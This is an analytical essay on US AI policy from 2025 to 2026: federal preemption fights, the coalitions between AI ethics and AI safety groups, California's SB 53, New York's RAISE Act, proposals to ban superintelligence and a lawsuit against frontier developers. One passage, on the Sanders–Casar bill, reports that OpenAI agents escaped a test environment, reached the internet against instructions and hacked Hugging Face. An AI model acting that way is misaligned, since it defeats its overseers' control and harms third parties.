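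The Future of Life Institute had published the 2023 pause letter, which DAIR accused of ignoring present harms. Three years later it signed a letter about chatbots, deepfake pornography and the effects of social media on young people that did not mention catastrophe. The signatories chose these topics partly to persuade Trahan, whom they praised as a champion of digital safety. They did not mention discrimination either, and no AI ethics research institute signed. They warned that Leading the Future, a political fund with backers from OpenAI and Andreessen's firm a16z, was spending heavily to promote deregulation.

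Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and have licensed outside auditors examine them twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft also protected whistleblowers and defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage. In return, states would lose for three years the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

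Under the draft, states could still regulate the use and deployment of AI. Frazier and a16z had recommended the same division between use and development. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, a requirement that Gebru and her co-authors had wanted since the pause letter. The draft would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call observed that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

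More than 130 groups responded on 18 June, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). They accepted that parts of the draft were worthwhile, but said Congress could pass those without banning state laws. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), they mainly argued that nobody can cleanly separate the use of AI from its development. If a state forbids a chatbot to explain how to build a bioweapon, the developer has to train the model to refuse. The signatories argued that the same applies to a model that generates images of child abuse and to an algorithm that denies loans based on race. A company could therefore claim that almost any rule about an AI system's behaviour regulates its development.

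This is similar to the argument AI Now and DAIR made in the April 2023 brief on the EU AI Act, that some risks are in the model itself. AI Now also signed the 2026 letter, which cited the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as evidence that the important safety work happens in training.

The argument works better for bioweapons than for loans. A state can fine a bank for discriminating without mentioning how anyone trained its software, and a court would probably treat that as a rule on use. The signatories' evidence that industry was "already running the play" was also weak. They cited an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objecting that a California bill on children and chatbots would make companies change how they train their models. The article was about whether the bill was constitutional, and no company had made that argument in a preemption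 case. But the signatories also pointed out that a company need not win such a case. An attorney general with a small budget may decide not to sue if it would first mean years of argument over the word "development".

Safety groups also objected, even though the draft would have given them much of what they had sought in SB 1047. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said that a national standard should protect "at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless its sponsors fixed the preemption clause. MacKenzie, writing for ARI in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American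 AI*, reported that more than 200 state lawmakers of both parties, from 42 states, had also asked Congress to reject the clause. The issues they cited included discrimination against workers and homebuyers, privacy, and the use of copyrighted work in training.

### Who signed

The table shows which of ten organisations signed Demand Progress's May 2025, November 2025 and June 2026 letters to Congress. EPIC is a privacy group that also works on AI discrimination, and Encode has campaigned on both present and future harms.

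| Organisation | Main concern | May 2025 | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | AI ethics | No | Yes | Yes |
| DAIR | AI ethics | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data & Society | AI ethics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Algorithmic Justice League | AI ethics | No | No | No |
| EPIC | Privacy and AI ethics | Yes | Yes | No |
| Encode | Both | Yes | Yes | No |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | AI safety | Yes | No | No |
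| Alliance for Secure AI | AI safety | No | Yes | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | AI safety | No | No | No |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | AI safety | No | No | No |

At least one ethics organisation and one safety organisation signed each of the three letters. This joint action was new for DAIR, because no safety organisation had signed the April 2023 brief.

Data & Society, whose director had told senators in 2023 that doomsday scenarios should not distract them, was the only one of the ten to sign all three letters. The two best-known safety organisations signed none of them, though the Future of Life Institute showed its opposition to preemption by signing the letter to Trahan. ARI and Encode did not sign in June 2026, but around that time they were working with Demand Progress and Public Citizen to collect thousands of petitions from Massachusetts voters against the draft's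 preemption clause.

Some of the signatures also need careful interpretation. The lists include "Cornell University", "New York City Public Schools", "Minnesota State Senate" and "Venice". Presumably someone who worked at each of these places filled in a form without a formal decision by the institution. For a small institute such as DAIR or AI Now, a signature is better evidence of what its leaders wanted, but weak evidence of how much effort they put into the campaign.

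Most of the signatories were unions, parents' groups, artists, consumer advocates and environmental organisations, and they were convened by Demand Progress, which belongs to neither the AI ethics nor the AI safety camp. Calling this an alliance between the two camps would overstate the importance of both. DAIR only had to agree to a text that a third party had written, so it did not have to approach ARI, negotiate with it or accept its leadership. The list of signatories was also so long that few readers would notice who else was on it. Some ethicists had been wary of working with safety groups, which they complained were richer and better organised, but this mattered less when another group was in charge.

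### Why defending laws is easier than writing one

Groups can defend existing laws together without persuading each other that each law is good, as long as every group thinks losing all the laws would be worse than keeping them all. Suppose a civil rights group values a law on hiring software at 10 points and thinks a law on frontier models does slight harm, worth minus 2. A safety group assigns the opposite values. If Congress cancels both laws, each group loses a net 8 points, so both will fight the ban.

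If the two groups tried to write a federal law together, with 100 inspectors to enforce it, the civil rights group might want 80 of them to examine hiring software, lending and benefits, while the safety group might want 80 to examine frontier models. They would have to settle this and also agree on what counts as a dangerous model, how large the fines should be and who can sue. Attention would then be scarce, as the distraction argument assumes. Defending existing state laws takes some campaigning, but it doesn't require the groups to divide a new regulator between them.

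Defenders of state AI laws also had less to negotiate with their opponents. The Leadership Conference's signatories wrote that the moratorium "cannot be saved through edits", and Demand Progress rejected every version of it. If either had offered to accept a shorter or narrower ban, its members would have had to choose which laws to give up. ARI might have preferred to keep the laws on frontier models, and EPIC the laws on discrimination.

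By the same arithmetic, Congress could divide the coalition with a narrower ban. If a ban cancelled only the law on frontier models, the civil rights group in the example would gain 2 points by letting it pass. The moratorium united the groups because it was so broad. Anyone who wanted to override only one set of state laws would have done better with a ban limited to that set.

Obernolte and Trahan moved in that direction after the criticism of their draft. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which was developed from the draft's framework, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic risks from frontier models, according to a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A state could still pass another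 law on hiring software. The safety groups would lose room to seek stronger state laws but gain federal audits and incident reporting, while the ethics groups would have much less to lose than before.

Public Knowledge, a technology policy group that signed the 2025 letters but not the June 2026 letter, supported the FRONTIER Act, according to Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI, praised the bill's narrower preemption and its audits. Public Knowledge is one organisation and belongs to neither research community, so its support is only weak evidence that the coalition would split over a bill that offered its members something they wanted. None of the AI ethics institutes in the table is known to have endorsed the bill. The names missing from the June 2026 letter do not show a split over it either, because the bill did not yet exist.

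The House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee, where LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending. Trahan has since revised it. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the revised bill with two rival bills on frontier AI as they stood on 4 December. None of the three would then have overridden stronger state laws, which they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". But Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking. Her bill may need Republican votes, and many Republicans wanted preemption more than any other part of the original bargain.

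If preemption stays out of these bills, ethics groups will no longer face a shared threat that gives them a reason to work with safety groups. All three bills would create a regulator to evaluate advanced models, which safety groups have wanted since at least 2023. The bills could pass without overriding any of the state discrimination laws that an institute such as DAIR wants to keep. To win its active support, the sponsors would have to offer provisions such as published training data or tests for bias, then persuade safety groups to let the regulator spend some of its time on them.

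## Frontier safety laws and proposed bans on superintelligence, 2025 and 2026

California enacted the first American law on frontier models in September 2025, and New York enacted the second in December. Both laws deal with catastrophes and contain no rules on discrimination or surveillance. Unions, parents' groups and privacy campaigners supported one or both anyway, but AI ethics researchers and their institutes largely stayed out of the campaigns. When safety groups and politicians later called for a ban on superintelligence, some of the best-known ethics researchers openly objected.

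### What SB 53 requires

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment how California should regulate frontier models. In June 2025 they published a report recommending a policy of "trust, but verify". Scott Wiener based SB 53 on the report, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented the law as a model for the country, since the federal government had failed to act.

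According to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the bill covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. Most of the duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must do three things:

1. publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and follow it;
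2. publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
3. send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model could do this by helping somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or by escaping control. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also report a model that deceives them, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. In *What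 They Are Saying*, Senator Scott Wiener's office called this last requirement a world first.

SB 53 contains less of what AI ethicists had asked for than SB 1047 did. Legislators removed the independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. They created no new liability for harm. Developers must publish a model's languages and intended uses, but not its training data. Like SB 1047, the law includes only a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

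Casper and colleagues had recommended process rules like these because such rules produce evidence, but SB 53 will produce it mainly for officials. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only annual summaries that don't identify developers. An academic who wants to know which company's model caused an incident will still have to learn it from the company, a whistleblower or a journalist.

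### Who supported SB 53

Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund as the third sponsor.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety sponsor | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Secure AI Project |
| Labour | Several unions, and members of the actors' union | California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, an ironworkers' council |
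| Other civil society | National Organization for Women, Latino Community Foundation, Accountable Tech | Common Sense Media, parents' groups, Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action |
| Anthropic | Came to favour the bill after amendments | Sent a letter of support |
| AI ethics research institutes | None known | None on the legislature's lists |

The Assembly committee's list of supporters has 56 entries, including three for Encode under slightly different names. It includes the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute as well as Rights4Girls and the ironworkers. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) has a similar list. Safety groups and advocacy groups that work on present harms were acting together, as they had in 2024.

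DAIR, AI Now, Data & Society and the Algorithmic Justice League are on neither list, as supporters or opponents. None of them is based in Sacramento, and an organisation may not register a position on a bill outside its field. DAIR, AI Now and Data & Society did nothing visible to help pass SB 53, but all three later defended the states' right to have such a law by signing the November 2025 letter against preemption, which would have cancelled SB 53 along with other state laws.

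The academics Wiener's office quoted in support of the bill mostly work on safety or risk management. Stuart Russell complained that AI companies face fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. An ethicist could agree with him and still think the first requirement should address a different problem.

In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce reprinted a letter in which Lofgren complained that SB 1047 dealt with hypothetical existential risks. Thirteen months later, in 2025, the chamber and two technology trade groups signed a letter objecting that SB 53 exempted small developers and so failed to address "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". The groups said they had taken the same view of small developers in 2024, but opposition to regulation still explains the chamber's support for both letters better than any settled view of the danger does.

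### New York's RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores wanted a law because he thought companies had not kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Hanna and Bender had called those commitments toothless at the time.

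In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill stricter than California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul obtained amendments before signing it in December, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the amended law as harmonised with SB 53. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) sets out where New York's law still goes further.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as signed |
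|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $30 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Oversight | Attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers |

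Accountable Tech (2025) supported the RAISE Act, as it had SB 1047. Youth activists, labour groups and Geoffrey Hinton also backed the act. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) gave parents much of the credit for the act's passage, although the law is about bioweapons and automated crime, not children's use of chatbots. The nearest thing to a comment from an AI ethics institute came from Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, who told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted the word "reasonable". His remark doesn't show whether he wanted the bill to pass.

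The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen's firm a16z, ran the campaign against the bill. Transformer found that the group had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against this and other New York bills. The group wrote in *Protect New York's Tech Economy* that the law "will have little impact on the safety of kids or consumers" and will hand the market to entrenched companies. Like Lofgren in 2024, the group faulted a bill on catastrophes for neglecting more ordinary harms. But Gounardes, who had also written a law to protect children on social media, told Transformer that the last lobbying this intense had been against that law.

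### The call to prohibit superintelligence

SB 53 and the RAISE Act let companies continue building larger models. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. The institute counts 134,015 signatures.

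CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* lists the most prominent signatories, including Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field. Prince Harry, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed. None of the people CBS names is an AI ethics researcher, though a few may be among the thousands who signed. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt gave reasons an ethicist might share, asking whether AI needed to "groom our kids" and make money from advertising.

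The organisers seem to have wanted such people to sign. In the preamble they mention economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties before they mention extinction. But the demand is narrower than the FAccT statement of 2023, which did not mention extinction or superintelligence. Someone who signs the Statement on Superintelligence has to think that a machine able to outperform people at nearly everything is at least plausible enough to prohibit, and Bender thinks nobody will ever build one.

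On 24 March 2026 the institute listed a second text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which is closer to the concerns of AI ethics. According to the institute's summary, the declaration warns that companies may replace people in ever more roles and concentrate power "in unaccountable institutions", and asks for AI that protects dignity and liberty. The summary describes the signatories as a broad coalition but doesn't name them, so it doesn't show whether AI ethics researchers signed. Six weeks later, Hanna and a guest on her podcast mocked the word "pro-human". The guest suggested "pro post-human" instead, a joke that fits the TESCREAL theory.

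### Hanna and Bender on Bernie Sanders

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel at the Capitol on the existential threat from AI, with guests including Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger. Sanders is a socialist with a long record on workers' rights, and he might have been the ideal ally for AI ethics researchers. He said at the panel that the world's richest people were building "a runaway train with no brakes" (Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026)).

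Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips of the panel on their podcast five days later, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, and objected to nearly all of it. Hanna was disappointed to see Sanders "going deeper and deeper into the doomer space" and said he mentioned data centres and labour only in asides. Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University, had been impressed by an earlier event where Sanders and union leaders talked about AI and workers, and could not understand what had happened to him since.

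Krueger had signed Hanna's brief on the EU AI Act in 2023, but Hanna now accused him of displacing accountability by talking about autonomous machines rather than the officials and managers who decide to connect them to critical systems. Bender admitted that Krueger did sound as if he was holding the companies responsible, and guessed that this was how safety campaigners had won Sanders over.

Maréchal contrasted how the panellists talked about AI with how people talk about nuclear weapons, the panel's favourite analogy. Nobody talks about a bomb as if it had decided to go off, she pointed out, so the responsibility stays with the people who own it. Bender added that nuclear treaties bind governments to limit their own conduct, whereas an AI treaty would have them make promises about private companies. The Montreal Protocol weakens her point, because governments promised in it to phase out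 chemicals that private companies made, and they did.

They also considered two arguments for cooperation that Maréchal said were common in Washington. The first was that progressives should work with effective altruists because both are fighting the tech right. Maréchal called this the fallacy that the enemy of my enemy is my friend, and said that effective altruists' spending on congressional primaries, think tanks and fellowships made it easier to believe. Bender thought neither side represented most people's interests.

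Maréchal had heard the second argument from progressive nonprofits, which proposed allying with people worried about extinction because policies that reduce discrimination and exploitation would also reduce extinction risk. She replied that this is impossible because the extinction risk "is made up", so anyone using the argument would be telling safety campaigners something false. But Haven had made much the same argument to senators in 2023, and her examples, such as disclosure of training data, did not depend on superintelligence. Maréchal's objection therefore applies to a promise to prevent the rise of a machine god but not to Haven's argument.

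Hanna also gave her first known opinion of SB 1047, saying that it had "foreclosed a lot of other policy" on discrimination, labour protections, copyright and data transparency, and Bender agreed. This applies the distraction argument to a particular bill, so it is easier to check. California passed its law requiring summaries of training data in the same session, so Hanna was wrong about data transparency. Her claim is stronger on discrimination, because AB 2930, the bill on automated decision tools, failed that year. But businesses had their own reasons to oppose AB 2930, and she gave no evidence that it would have passed without SB 1047.

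Some of the factual objections on the podcast now look weak. When Krueger said that leading companies were using AI to write almost all of their code, Hanna called it "bullshit" and asked for evidence. By September, Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. Hanna also said that Tegmark was not at all concerned about the consolidation of power, although his institute had just put a warning about it in its declaration. She could reasonably have answered that such a warning is easy to include.

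### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements (Senator Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). A new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

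The prison terms address one of the podcast's complaints. Sanders's panellists had talked about machines with goals of their own, but his bill would punish the people who build them. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quotes a warning from the launch against letting "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". Gebru and her co-authors had also opposed this in their reply to the pause letter.

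The bill also came shortly after OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet against instructions and hacked Hugging Face, a company that had opposed SB 1047. The journalist Leigh Phillips recounts the incident in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), and criticises people on the left who still reject warnings about AI risk as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps to sell it. He names Bender and Hanna as perhaps the most vocal of them. He argues that the lesson of the boy who cried wolf is that wolves exist, and that unions and the state should confront the real dangers together. Others on the left were unpersuaded, including Nathan Robinson of *Current Affairs*, who had come to find AI tools powerful but still asked how they could kill everyone.

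For someone who shares Bender's view, banning superintelligence would have no effect, but the pause would stop companies from developing systems they are working on now. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes a similar point from the libertarian side, objecting that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. An ethicist who wants the industry to slow down might therefore welcome the bill while rejecting its title. She would still need to know what rules the new department would write before lifting the pause. If those rules covered only loss of control, companies could resume work with no new duties to data labellers or to people their systems had refused loans.

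She would also have to accept the coalition's other members. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the two agreed in Washington on 15 September that AI was dangerous and that the government was too slow to restrain it. Tegmark had boasted at the April panel of a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", and Hanna responded with "endless screaming". Maréchal regarded the technology industry's alliance with the Trump administration as the real emergency. People who share that view would have a reason to avoid a coalition with Bannon, Trump's former strategist, even if they had no objection to the bill.

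### Gebru's charge of regulatory capture

Gebru gave two interviews in the weeks after the bill's launch. In the first, on 1 October, she said that technology leaders were marketing faulty systems as "superpowerful" and lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. "What is actually happening is regulatory capture", she said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). Two days earlier, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, according to Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026). Her charge fits that ceremony well but fits the Sanders–Casar bill badly, since companies that want to regulate themselves would not want a department that can send their staff to prison.

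On 5 November, Duran (2026) published a longer conversation with Gebru, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*. Gebru recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change. He told her that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. She said that men like him publish a letter every few years, citing the Future of Life Institute's letters of 2015 and 2023. She reads in them a coded message that the machine will bring utopia if "we, the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

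Musk founded xAI in the year of the pause letter, which supports her argument. The 2025 statement is harder to read as an advertisement for AI companies, because a prohibition would apply to the good guys as well. Tegmark told CBS that he had written to the chief executives of the major American developers but did not expect any of them to sign. He said he wanted to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until the government stepped in.

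### The Public Citizen lawsuit

On 12 November, a week after Gebru's second interview, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported that month in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

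California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Lawyers normally use it against present harms such as false advertising and hidden fees. It can also support a case about a future catastrophe, because a judge may order a company to stop an unfair practice before the worst has happened. But private plaintiffs must first show that the practice has already cost them money or property, so the risk of extinction alone is not enough to sue. A group can sometimes meet this requirement with money it has spent countering the practice, as the state's supreme court held in 2023.

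The executives' warnings are useful to the plaintiffs because the companies can't easily disown them. If the warnings are sincere, the companies are knowingly exposing the public to a terrible risk for profit, and if they are exaggerated, the companies have been misleading people about their products, as Gebru says. Either could count as an unfair or deceptive practice, so safety campaigners and AI ethicists could both have reason to support the case. Its method also suits the ethicists, because Gebru wants companies to be liable under existing laws and the case needs no new regulator or licence.

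However, a judge who thought the warnings were sincere might consider stopping development, while one who thought they were marketing would have reason only to order the companies to stop exaggerating and perhaps to repay customers. The plaintiffs have asked for a halt, so they need the court to believe the warnings. No AI ethics researcher is known to have commented on the suit by early December. If it reaches trial, the companies' lawyers could cite Bender's testimony that such scenarios are imaginary, as Lofgren did against SB 1047.
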